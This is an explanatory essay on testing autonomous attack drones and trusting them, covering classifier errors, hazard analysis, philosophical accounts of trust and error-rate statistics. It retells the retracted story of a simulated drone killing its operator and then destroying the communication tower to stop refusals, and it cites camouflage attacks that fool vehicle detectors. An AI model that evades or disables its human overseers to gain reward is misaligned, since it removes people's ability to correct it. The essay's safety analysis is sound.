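Good training pictures are scarce. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a public collection of military vehicles with about 50 pictures of each type, mostly sharp and with the vehicle in the middle, while pictures from military operations and exercises include bad weather, camouflage and small, distant objects. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used 24 training pictures per type. It found that camouflaged vehicles usually remained visible in close-ups from the ground, but camouflage hid the details that distinguish similar types. The example drone doesn't distinguish one armoured vehicle from another, but a version that had to tell enemy carriers from friendly ones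 would depend on those details.

Enemies will also try to deceive the classifier. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), camouflage designed to fool detectors cut one detector's score on a standard measure from 99.5% to 38.2%. This mainly shows that a drone may miss vehicles. Decoys are more dangerous to bystanders because they attract attacks. A strike on a decoy beside an occupied house can kill the people inside.

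A reviewer can look for many of these problems before the drone is used. The simplest check is to repeat Shaya's experiment and see how well a classifier does without the vehicles. If it does well, its test scores mean little. The reviewer can also test it in places, seasons and weather that its makers never photographed. If it does badly in the new places, the makers can add artificial pictures of them to its training data. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method improved detectors by 4% to 23% over training only on real pictures from the original region.

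Software can also check for distribution shift during a flight. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends judging such software by its speed as well as its accuracy. Speed matters here because the example drone dives after a few video frames. An alarm that takes a minute would come too late to stop the dive, though it could prevent the next launch.

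### Selecting the wrong target

The example drone's rule of several high scores in a row protects against flickering labels like those of the Uber test car, but not against a steady mistake. The frames show the same tractor from almost the same angle in the same light, so whatever fooled the classifier in the first frame will probably fool it in the next four. Five wrong high scores in a row are therefore much more likely than one in 3.2 million, which would be the chance if each frame had an independent 5% chance of a wrong high score. A reviewer can test this by filming one tractor for a minute and counting how often the classifier's errors come in runs.

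Even a perfect classifier can't correct a target profile that is too broad, such as one that includes armoured ambulances. This mistake should be caught before launch, when someone who knows the area can list everything there that fits the profile and ask whether the commander would want to hit each item.

A robot can kill the wrong person because its targeting information is out of date. Suppose an operator draws the boundary of a drone's target area from pictures taken six hours earlier, and a friendly company has since driven its vehicles into that area. If the drone strikes at the end of a 40-minute flight, its information will be six hours and forty minutes old. The operator will see nothing odd on the screen, because the drone hasn't malfunctioned. UNIDIR's list of causes of failure includes changes after launch in the environment or in the reasons for using force. The best warning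 is the age of the information, so the launch procedure should display it and require a fresh report of where friendly troops are. A shorter flight also reduces the risk.

More capable systems can fail in a stranger way, as a well-known story illustrates. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the U.S. Air Force's head of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone to a conference in London. According to the conference report, which the software developer Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, the drone's task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. The drone had learned in training that destroying sites was the preferred outcome, and when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. In PolitiFact's summary, trainers then taught the drone not to do this, and it destroyed the communication tower that the operator was using.

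None of this happened. An Air Force spokesperson called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* reported that Hamilton said he had misspoken. He still thought the outcome plausible, saying, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to".

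The story is a clear example of a badly specified goal, though it is not evidence of how often machines do such things. Suppose a system gets a point for each site it destroys and nothing for obeying. It then misses a point whenever the operator refuses a strike. If it can plan, and its plans can include the operator, it scores more by preventing refusals. With a penalty for killing the operator, it could still destroy the communications tower. It would be better to award points only for strikes the operator has approved, because the system would then get nothing if the operator were dead or the link broken. Even so, it might gain by making a doubtful target look more convincing to the operator.

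The example drone can't do any of this, since it has no model of its operator and doesn't plan. If a system does both, testers should run many simulations in which the operator often refuses, and check whether the system starts to treat the operator or the radio link differently.

### Attacking and calling it off

After the drone has chosen a target, it can still miss, as one apparently did in Zaporizhzhia, or someone can walk into its path. Whether anyone can prevent a death then depends on what they can do in the last few seconds.

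*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), from an American think tank, describes a case in which human control prevented a strike on the wrong target. On 17 April 1999 an American aircraft launched a weapon at a suspected radar in Serbia. An officer steered the weapon remotely, using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

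The officer needed a working link, a clear picture, enough time and an empty field. Suppose the example drone's dive lasts six seconds. The video reaches the operator half a second late, the operator takes three seconds to notice a child and press "abort", and the command takes another half-second to arrive. That leaves two seconds. If the drone needs two seconds to pull out of a dive, there is no margin, and with any further delay the abort will come too late to save the child, even if the function works as designed.

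The abort function can also fail outright. Jamming may block the command, or the software may respond to it while the drone is searching but not during the dive. Testers would miss the second fault if they sent the command only during the search. They need to send it at every stage, including the last seconds of the dive, and check where the drone goes afterwards, since it is still carrying an explosive charge.

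Someone has to decide long before the flight what a drone should do if it loses its radio link. If it carries on, an enemy with a jammer can turn a supervised weapon into a fully autonomous one. If it flies home, the enemy can defeat it by jamming, which is precisely why many armies want autonomous drones. A reviewer should find out which behaviour the makers chose, then cut the link at each stage of a test flight to check that the drone follows it.

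### When no single fault explains the accident

A Patriot killed an American pilot in April 2003 only because a false radar track, a forgotten mode and an ambiguous order coincided. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means there is no slack between the parts, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

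Perrow's main example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one. Each fault was simple, but nobody had planned for all of them at once.

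Scharre thinks autonomous weapons will have accidents of this kind, and that war makes them worse. One reason is speed. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs contributed to a fall of nearly 10% in minutes. Regulators have since introduced automatic halts in trading, but no regulator can halt two sides' weapons on a battlefield if they start reacting to each other. Another reason is that enemies look for weaknesses to exploit, unlike the staff of a nuclear plant.

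Scharre also points out that identical machines share their flaws. Human soldiers make mistakes, but thousands of them are unlikely to make the same one on the same day. If 200 drones ran the same classifier and it mistook a local type of tractor for an armoured vehicle, all 200 would tend to attack that type of tractor. He therefore asks how much damage one weapon could do before somebody can correct it, and then how much all the copies in use could do together. By this measure, an autonomous weapon can be riskier than a human-controlled one even if it fails less often.

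Perrow's theory is weakest in calling accidents "inevitable", because that claim is hard to disprove. An accident confirms it, but a long run without one may just mean that nobody has waited long enough. The theory is more useful as a guide to design, where it suggests building in slack, such as a pause before an attack, and accepting that some targets will escape.

Other researchers reply that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled technology for years with very few serious accidents, usually citing the U.S. Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. These "high-reliability organisations" listen to whoever knows most, whatever their rank, study small failures before they become large ones, and let people on the spot depart from procedure when it stops making sense. But *Machine Failing* notes that much of this research covers operations in which people don't have to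 balance safety against the demands of fighting an enemy. These habits also work only while people can still influence what happens. An excellent crew might decide not to launch a drone, but it can't correct the drone's mistakes after the link is lost.

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote *Machine Failing*, argues that both camps look too late, because the decisive errors often occur years earlier, when a military buys software and contractors write it. According to one study he cites, 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in military aviation are made at the concept stage. American military software has traditionally followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials set the requirements first and users try the system near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley, the Army psychologist, tested an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect could change its settings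 by landing on it. The Army issued the panel to soldiers anyway because it had already paid for it.

Ding's clearest case is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew steered the ship by touch screen and had become confused about which station was controlling it. The Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own experts on interface design. It surveyed its crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding contrasts this with planning software used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked closely with users from the start, and when it began to fail under the number of flights, they repaired it within 12 hours. He concedes that this was a single mission, and that a planning error there would have been less deadly than an error by a weapon.

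Ding also uses the Dhahran accident to support his theory. Technical staff knew the cause and had written a correction, so he argues that it was neither a "normal" accident nor one that a better organisational culture in the Army could have prevented. Ding is surely right that the developers misjudged how soldiers would use the Patriot. But Perrow's followers could cite the half-finished modification that Skeel describes, which combined two pieces of code that were tolerable alone but dangerous together. And the Army could have told its crews to restart the computer every few hours, which is an organisational remedy. The modification is also a reason to doubt Ding's advice that developers revise software more often in response to users. Programmers changed the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict, and one of those changes seems to have made the rounding error matter.

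A reviewer can use all three theories, even though Dhahran doesn't show which is right. For the example drone, the reviewer would look for places where one failure leads straight to an attack, ask whether junior soldiers can stop a launch, and find out whether any soldiers tried the drone while its makers could still change it.

### A hazard analysis for the example drone

Engineers bring such questions together in a hazard analysis, a table with one row for each way in which the system could do harm. The analyst starts with a specific death and writes down how it would come about, what would give warning of it, what would prevent it, and what danger would remain. Four rows for the example drone might look like this:

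| What goes wrong | How someone dies | Warning before use | Check or limit | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The position estimate drifts under jamming | The drone leaves the search area and hits a friendly carrier | In long test flights, two position estimates move apart | Block attacks when the estimates disagree, and keep the boundary well away from friendly troops | Both estimates may be wrong in the same way |
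| The classifier gives a tractor a high score | The drone attacks a farmer | Scores stay high when testers blank out the vehicle | Test on local farm vehicles, including from the angle of the dive | Vehicles that nobody thought to photograph |
| Friendly troops enter the area after the last report | The drone correctly finds an armoured vehicle and kills its crew | The report is hours old | Confirm positions just before launch, and shorten the flight | Troops who move without reporting it |
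| The abort command comes too late | The drone hits someone who has walked up to the target | Commands sent during the dive fail in trials | Dive more slowly, and don't use the drone near houses | A person who appears in the last two seconds |

The analyst then decides which rows matter most. Many organisations score each row for likelihood and severity and multiply the two, but for a new weapon the likelihoods are often guesses. Scharre's questions are easier to answer. The tractor row affects every copy of the drone, so it should come before the friendly-troops row, which depends on conditions in one area on one day. The analyst can also look for a single limit that reduces the risk in several rows. Cutting the flight from forty minutes to ten would reduce the worst drift from 480 metres to 120 and leave troops less time to move in.

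A table like this treats hazards one at a time, which Perrow warned against, so the analyst should also look for events that cause several of them at once. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had backup generators in case it lost power and walls in case of flooding. In 2011 an earthquake cut the power, and the tsunami it caused came over the walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators. For the example drone, jamming is the obvious candidate. It can corrupt the position estimate and block the abort command at the same time, so the operator's abort button can't count as protection against drift. Jamming needs its own row, with a safeguard that depends on neither satellites nor radio, such as an onboard timer that disarms the charge after ten minutes.

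## Whether trust requires a conscious machine

Before anyone gathers evidence about the example drone, its users have to decide what the evidence must show. If they only need to rely on the drone, they need proof that it behaves predictably where they plan to use it. If they need interpersonal trust, they also have to learn something about its values, and some philosophers think only a conscious being can have the right values.

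### Good will

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on her, means depending on her good will and accepting that she could do harm if she had less of it than expected. Baier's example of mere reliance is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed but not betrayed, because they were counting on his habits rather than on any concern he had for them.

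People can also rely on someone they distrust. Baier writes that after a poisoning scare, shoppers who no longer trust one another may still rely on everyone's fear of the new security guards. Much military discipline works the same way. A commander who doubts a soldier's character can still count on the soldier's fear of a court martial.

On Baier's account, when someone trusts another person with something she values, she usually lets that person decide, within limits, how to look after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond those limits, even if she meant well. The sergeant who searches the fields has such discretion, whereas the example drone will not protect anything that its operator's settings leave out.

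In one of Baier's cases, soldiers who lay down their arms and raise a white flag trust the enemy not to shoot. This case is slightly awkward for her because the enemy may hold fire out of decency or fear of punishment, and the soldiers can't tell which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, critics think good will is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust strangers without assuming they wish them well, and a con man relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Some philosophers replace good will with moral integrity. Others think trusting someone just means judging the risk to be low, in which case a commander could trust a drone exactly as he trusts a sergeant. The usual objection to this last view is that it doesn't account for the difference between betrayal and disappointment.

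### Roff and Danks's argument

Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, apply the distinction to soldiers. These are slides from a talk, and the two published their argument at length in 2018. They call reliance "thin" trust, which means knowing what something will do in familiar situations. Interpersonal trust is "thick", and means knowing why someone acts, which helps to predict what she will do in a situation that neither party has met before. The argument has five steps:

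1. Soldiers only need to rely on their equipment. A rifle has no reasons for what it does, so it is enough that it works predictably.
2. Soldiers need interpersonal trust in each other, because battlefields change quickly and no training can cover every situation.
3. An autonomous weapon isn't predictable in the way that a rifle is. It can do new things in familiar situations, and it adapts to unfamiliar ones.
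4. Soldiers therefore need interpersonal trust in the weapon, which means understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions.
5. Armed forces buy weapons, train with them and deploy them in ways that give soldiers no chance to gain this understanding.

Roff and Danks conclude that soldiers currently have no way to develop the trust they need. They also conclude that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for the next generation of weapons, a result they call paradoxical. They suggest three remedies and think armies may need all of them. A specialist handler could work with the machine, as handlers do with military animals. The whole unit could train with it, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. And armies could change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands what the machines are for.

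The third step depends heavily on the kind of weapon. Roff and Danks have in mind a machine that selects targets, notices and responds to changes in its situation, and makes plans that reach beyond its immediate goal. They place such machines in the near future. The example drone only selects targets. It can surprise people in a few ways, for instance by attacking a tractor, but all it can do is fly its pattern, dive or go home. A commander can list everything it might do, but can't predict which vehicle it might attack.

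The fourth step also overlooks that, if a machine is predictable only in familiar situations, soldiers could keep it out of new ones instead of trying to understand it well enough to predict what it would do there.

### Whether limits on use restore predictability

Danks seems open to this. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, he gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who sends it in doesn't know how it will move through the room or whom it will classify as hostile. Danks also says that AI researchers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but that these systems are much worse at identifying which context they are in or detecting that it has changed.

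This suggests that the machine should work within a context and a person should check that the context is the right one. Danks wants someone to make a "go/no-go" decision before each mission, because there may be no way to recall the weapon afterwards. He is wary of an off switch that works during the mission, since the enemy will try hard to press it. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that unreliability restricts how, when and where armies may use these weapons, but that it doesn't support a blanket conclusion about all of them.

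For the example drone, the limits might be a ten-minute flight over one field, in clear daylight, after a scout has reported that the field contains two enemy carriers and nothing else. The commander then doesn't need to know why a tractor scored 0.94, because there are no tractors in the field. Suppose trials in matching conditions show one wrong attack in 200 flights. If the commander launches 40 drones, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. That may be far too high, but the commander can estimate it without predicting each flight or knowing why the drone attacks a given target.

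But a commander can set the area and time of a flight more easily than control what happens there. An ambulance can drive into the field in the sixth minute. The enemy also has good reason to create conditions that the testers never tried. The longer the flight, the more the outcome depends on the drone detecting such changes, which Danks thinks these systems do badly. Limits on use are therefore a good answer to Roff and Danks for a short flight over a place that somebody has just checked, but a poor one for a weapon that circles for six hours waiting for a target, unless somebody can keep checking the area.

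Limits like these are also closer to control than to trust. Past a certain point, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less she trusts that person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry. Governments seem comfortable with relying on control. McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, observes that international talks on these weapons are full of references to human control and hardly ever mention trust. For weapons as simple as the example drone, "control" is probably the better word.

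### Values and beliefs without experience

Limits won't be enough for every weapon, so it matters whether a machine must be conscious to have Roff and Danks's "values, beliefs and dispositions". If it must, soldiers could never have interpersonal trust in a non-conscious machine. But if inner states that serve the same function are enough, a machine might have them without experiencing anything.

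In the interview, Danks says that to trust a system in a new situation, people need to know what it prioritises, how it "values the world" and what it can do. An engineer could tell them all of this about a machine that feels nothing.

The example drone has simple versions of beliefs, values and dispositions. Its "belief" about an object is the object's score. Its threshold functions partly as a value, because raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 makes the drone miss more tanks and attack fewer tractors, a choice that would seem cautious in a person. Its dispositions include flying home after forty minutes.

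Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, develops this approach furthest. She holds that people who trust such a weapon must trust that it knows enough about the world, itself and its situation to justify what it does. She starts from a traditional definition of knowledge as true belief held on good grounds. Suppose a soldier decides that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. The soldier may be right, but only by luck, because the charity also treats fighters.

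Good grounds for a belief aren't always enough, even when the belief is true. In another of Devitt's cases, a tank crew is about to fire at a building when its normally reliable data feed shows civilians walking past. The enemy has faked the feed to stop the attack, but by coincidence there really are civilians outside. The crew's belief is true and reasonable, but it has no connection with the people in the street. Devitt borrows a stricter condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which requires that the crew would not have believed civilians were there if there had been none.

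A good test for a classifier, based on Nozick's condition, is whether its score would fall if the armoured vehicle weren't there. Shaya's experiment with blanked-out vehicles tests this without needing a theory of consciousness.

Devitt also describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses its communications, the camera alone may not be enough to justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. To respond this way, it needs an inner state that changes when the evidence gets worse and a rule that connects this state to what it does next, but it doesn't need to feel unsure.

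By this standard, the example drone falls short mainly because it represents so little. It has no internal state that stands for a child, a surrender or a death. The sergeant holds her fire when she sees a child beside the vehicle, but the drone attacks anyway because the child doesn't affect its score. Consciousness wouldn't help the child if the drone still couldn't detect children. A second classifier that detected people, with a rule to break off the attack when it found them, might help without making the drone conscious.

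Using human words for these states is risky, however. Roff and Danks warn that ideas such as reasons and desires may not fit a machine, particularly one that learns. A cautious person tends to be cautious about houses and bystanders as well as tractors. An operator who thinks of a drone with a high threshold as "cautious" may expect the same of it, even though the threshold only affects which objects it attacks.

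### Mercy and the right reasons

Many people will find this account inadequate. Good will, as Baier describes it, seems to involve caring about someone, and it is hard to see how a number could do that. A soldier who spares a wounded enemy may do so because she can imagine being him. She knows what pain is like, and that death would end everything for him. She can also show mercy that her orders don't require, whereas a machine without such understanding will spare only the people its designers thought of and others who happen to resemble those people.

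Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections to autonomous weapons that support this feeling. One is that moral judgement isn't a matter of following a procedure, so no programmer can write it down for a machine. The other is that even if programmers managed it, and the machine always did the right thing, it wouldn't be doing it for the right reasons.

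Suppose two soldiers each spare a prisoner, one because the man is helpless and the other because someone is filming. Most people would think less of the second soldier, and they would also worry about what he does when nobody is filming. That worry is about prediction, and a version of it applies to machines. If a drone holds its fire near people in every test, its testers should find out whether it is responding to the people or to something that happened to accompany them, such as the bright vests the test actors wore. The rest of the objection is a claim about moral worth, which may well be correct but does not help a commander predict whether the drone will attack a tractor.

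The strongest evidence against requiring consciousness is the behaviour of conscious soldiers. People who knew what pain and death are have carried out massacres throughout history, and some were cruel because they knew. Mercy may require consciousness, but hatred and revenge require it too. A commander who learned that a weapon was conscious would still have to find out what it wanted before trusting it.

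Wood (2026) points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people trust each other even though nobody can see how another person reaches a decision. Trust therefore doesn't require transparency. But a soldier has a lifetime of experience with people, and can often guess what another person will do by asking what she would do herself. She can't do this with a classifier, whose mistakes may be unlike any that a person would make. A sergeant who is excellent at recognising tanks in sunshine will probably not mistake a barn for one in the rain. That conclusion is much less safe for a classifier that does equally well in sunshine, so the classifier needs more testing than the sergeant does.

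### Whether any of these machines is conscious

Nobody can test a machine directly for consciousness. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, declines to use a complete theory of consciousness because nobody has produced one. Without an agreed theory, researchers have to use indirect evidence. They can check whether an AI system has features that particular theories associate with consciousness, such as a central store of information that many processes share, but the result is only as reliable as the theory. They can also ask the system about itself or study how it behaves.

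Most of the current debate about machine consciousness is about large language models, the software behind chatbots. These models produce fluent descriptions of feelings, but they were trained on human text, which is full of such descriptions. A model's statement that it is conscious is therefore weak evidence. A statement that it is not conscious is also weak evidence, because its developers may have trained it to say so.

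The classifier on the example drone is a much simpler case than a language model. The drone's software does not describe or monitor its own processing in the way many theories of consciousness require, and few researchers would consider it a serious candidate. A military could connect a language model to the classifier, for example by having the model plan missions for small drones, but doubt about whether the model was conscious would not extend to the classifier. Whether either one is conscious is not a measure of its reliability.

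### The dignity objection

Some critics would object even to autonomous weapons that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that "death by algorithm" violates human dignity because machines have no understanding of what it means to take a life. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, whom Haiden also quotes, object to the process that leads to the killing. They argue that the weapon treats a person as something to be processed statistically and can't weigh what that person is worth.

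Haiden thinks these critics are really objecting to "non-conscious on conscious violence". He imagines a sophisticated machine that deliberates at length about how to preserve life, accepts great risks to itself and kills only to protect people. It would hardly be mindless, and it would never shoot out of fear or revenge. Haiden argues that critics who still object to this machine do so because it feels nothing.

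Haiden doesn't find the critics' reasons conclusive. Heyns feared that people who can kill at the press of a button will start to think of their enemies as vermin. Haiden calls this speculative, and says that governments could guard against it by counting and investigating every death. Critics also say that nobody can plead with a machine. Haiden replies that people might be safer surrendering to a machine that always stops when they drop their weapons than to soldiers who might torture them. That's a fair reply if the machine can recognise surrender, but the example drone can't, so the people in front of it have no way to give up.

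Another objection is that these weapons deprive soldiers of the chance to act morally. Haiden answers that somebody still decides to launch them.

Haiden takes more seriously the idea that using such a weapon expresses disrespect. Suppose a newspaper sends a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. Even if she writes a careful and honest review, the newspaper seems to have slighted him. But the pianist might be delighted if she is widely read and her review helps his career. Haiden concludes that what an act expresses depends partly on how people interpret it, and he leaves the matter open.

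Landmines are a difficulty for both sides. A mine isn't conscious, and nobody decides which person will step on it. If the dignity objection is sound, it probably counts against anti-personnel mines too, which many of its supporters would welcome. But then the problem is much older than AI, and depends more on nobody choosing the victim than on how intelligent the machine is. The objection also applies equally to a weapon with a perfect record and one that often hits the wrong people, so although it gives a government a reason to refuse to use a weapon, it doesn't help an operator judge how far to rely on one.

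### The people on the ground

The villagers beside the search area haven't seen any test results, and nobody asked them whether they accept the risk. In 2011 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that robots would lose wars in which an army needs the trust of such people. In a counter-insurgency, armed groups hide among civilians, and soldiers have to win the civilians over to their own side. Simpson thought that this kind of trust usually depends on believing that the other party has a good character and acts from it. Robots have no character, and robots that follow rules will sometimes do perverse things. Simpson added that if engineers ever gave robots a character, people would have to care about the robots too, so using them in place of soldiers would no longer avoid sending someone to die.

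He also thought that civilians would see a government as less committed if it sent robots instead of risking its own soldiers, because it could leave whenever it liked.

Each part of this argument has a plausible reply. Villagers can't easily judge the character of foreign soldiers either, since soldiers act under orders and may behave well only to avoid punishment. People also trust others on much narrower grounds than character. A driver can trust a mechanic to repair a car without knowing whether he is honest in his private life. And a government whose soldiers aren't dying may face less pressure at home to withdraw, so its use of robots could be a sign that it intends to stay. Researchers would need to survey people in places where robots operate to learn which of these effects is larger, since philosophical argument can't settle it.

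For an attack drone, Simpson's conclusion seems right for a simpler reason. Villagers have no dealings with the example drone that could lead them to trust it. They can judge only the army that launches it, based on whether the army keeps its drones away from houses, admits its mistakes and stops using the drones after making one.

### Performance trust and moral trust

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found a similar division in everyday language, according to Wood's summary of their work. They sorted the words people use for trust into four groups. "Reliable" and "capable" belong to performance trust, and "sincere" and "ethical" to moral trust. People usually want both kinds from each other, but mostly want performance from machines.

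Hitting targets reliably and sparing civilians can conflict. Wood describes a system that finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them very well, but takes no account of how many civilians are nearby. Another system might strike less reliably because its designers limited its use of force near civilians. A single score for "trustworthiness" would hide this difference. Trust also depends on the system's purpose. Peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that a unit fighting another army trusts completely.

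Malle and Ullman's four groups can be turned into a list of things to show about the example drone:

| Quality | What it would mean for the example drone | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | It can find armoured vehicles and hit them | Test flights over fields like those in the search area |
| Reliable | It still does so at dusk, in rain and after two days switched on | Tests across all the conditions in which anyone may use it |
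| Ethical | It doesn't attack when bystanders are close | No test can show this, because the drone has no such function |
| Sincere | The operator's screen shows what the drone is really doing | Compare the screen with the drone's own log after each flight |

The drone can't hold back when bystanders are present, so the commander has to exercise restraint in advance by choosing an area without them. Trust in the commander's restraint is ordinary interpersonal trust, and it is reasonable to ask for it. Calling a machine "sincere" is a stretch, since a misleading screen is a fault rather than a lie, and Wood also doubts that an AI system could be sincere. But an accurate display gives the operator some of what sincerity gives a soldier's comrades.

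*Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise defines trust in AI as a set of expectations about its behaviour, with no reference to intentions or morality. It adds that good performance isn't enough for trust, which also depends on how an army organises, leads and trains its people.

### Soldiers as handlers

Wood's proposal is mainly about the soldiers who work with the robots. He thinks they should see themselves as handlers of opaque machines rather than as users, much like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. A handler doesn't know what happens in a dog's brain, but she knows the dog and can often sense when it is likely to misbehave.

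Handlers would join while engineers were still training the system. They would see what data it learned from and which mistakes it made, and would try to trick it. In the field, they would decide whether it was safe to "take off the leash", and would halt a strike they thought too dangerous. Afterwards they would help find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Wood also thinks this makes responsibility clearer, because handlers answer for the machine as they would for a dog.

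A handler of the example drone might remember that an early version kept attacking hay trailers when the sun was low, and refuse to launch it on a bright evening. Roff and Danks say soldiers lack this kind of knowledge. JSP 936, the British armed forces' rules on AI, partly addresses the gap by requiring continuous assessment of a system throughout its life, according to *Principles into Practice*. But an assessor's report isn't the same as a handler's experience, and it may never reach the soldier who launches the drone.

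Wood's proposal is weakest where it links familiarity to accurate prediction. He observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about animal behaviour. In a footnote, he concedes that owners aren't always as good as psychologists at predicting what their pets will do, though they can tell when something is wrong. A reviewer should fear a drone crew that trusts its machine more but predicts its behaviour less accurately. Wood offers no experiment in which handlers predicted a machine's mistakes better than ordinary operators did. An army could run one fairly cheaply by showing both groups scenes that the classifier has already scored and asking them to guess where it went wrong.

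Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs fails in several ways. Machines that share software can all make the same mistake, whereas a dog's mistake is confined to that dog. Handlers would also have to learn different warning signs, because machines err through bad data, programming errors or jamming rather than fear or frenzy. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a 2009 report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, which defeats the purpose of sending one. He suggests pairing a soldier with particular software that can move between machines, so that losing a machine matters less. But he still wants handlers to regard the system as a teammate, whether or not it really is an agent, and this seems likely to make the attachment worse.

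The example drone adds further difficulties. Its only sign comparable to a dog's ears or posture is a confidence score, which may be high even when the classifier is wrong. The drone explodes the first time it succeeds, so its handler can get to know only the software it shares with other drones, not the individual drone. If jamming cuts the link, she may never learn what it attacked, and she can't develop good instincts from results she doesn't see. A software update may also make her instincts out of date by changing how the classifier scores every vehicle in the area, even though the drone looks the same. She would then have to repeat her attempts to trick it before launching it again.

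## Testing how often the robot will be wrong

Suppose the example drone's makers fly it 300 times over a test range with tractors, lorries and a few old tanks, and it never attacks anything except a tank. A commander who wants to use it needs to know how likely it is to attack something else on its next flight, over a road between two villages. Testers can use the 300 flights to calculate an upper limit on the drone's error rate at the range. They must then judge whether that limit also holds over the road, and they get this judgement wrong more often than the calculation.

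### What 300 clean flights prove

Let p be the chance that the drone attacks the wrong thing on any one flight. If the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without a wrong attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of 300 flights without a wrong attack is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean record over 300 flights is therefore evidence against an error rate of 1%, but doesn't rule it out.

Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They look for the highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

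(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. After 300 flights without a wrong attack, the bound is 1%. A maker who claims fewer than one wrong attack in 1,000 flights needs about 3,000 such flights to support the claim.

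A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n. If one of 200 flights ends in a wrong attack, the bound is about 2.4%. At that rate, a commander who launches 40 drones would face a roughly 60% chance of at least one wrong attack, compared with 18% at the observed rate of 0.5%.

The 95% describes the testing method rather than this particular drone. If an army tested twenty designs that all had an error rate of exactly 1%, on average one of them would complete 300 flights without a mistake. A maker could also restart the trials after every failure until it got a set with no mistakes, so a reviewer should ask for the results of every flight, including those in abandoned trials.

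The flights also have to be independent and varied. If all 3,000 pass over the same ten tractors, they mostly test the classifier on those ten, and it could still misclassify another model of tractor every time.

### From false alarms to wrong attacks

Makers often test the classifier separately on pictures, because this costs less than test flights. Suppose it detects 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly labels 1% of other objects as armoured vehicles (its false alarm rate). If drones with this classifier examine 10,000 objects, of which 100 are armoured vehicles, it selects 95 of the 100. It also selects 99 of the other 9,900 objects, so more than half of its 194 selections are wrong.

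This happens because other objects vastly outnumber armoured vehicles, so even a small share of them is a large number. Changing the false alarm rate or the mix of objects changes the result a lot:

| Armoured vehicles among 10,000 objects | False alarm rate | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |
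| 10 | 0.1% | 9 or 10 | 10 | 51% |

The example drone dives on the first object it selects. With 100 armoured vehicles and a false alarm rate of 1%, it would be about as likely to attack something else as an armoured vehicle, assuming objects turn up in random order.

Test collections often contain about as many tanks as other things, as in the row with 5,000 armoured vehicles, so they make a classifier look much safer than it would be over farmland. The share of wrong selections can also rise during a war even if the drone stays the same. If an army destroys nine out of ten enemy vehicles and sends drones after the rest, a larger share of the drones' attacks will be on the wrong things.

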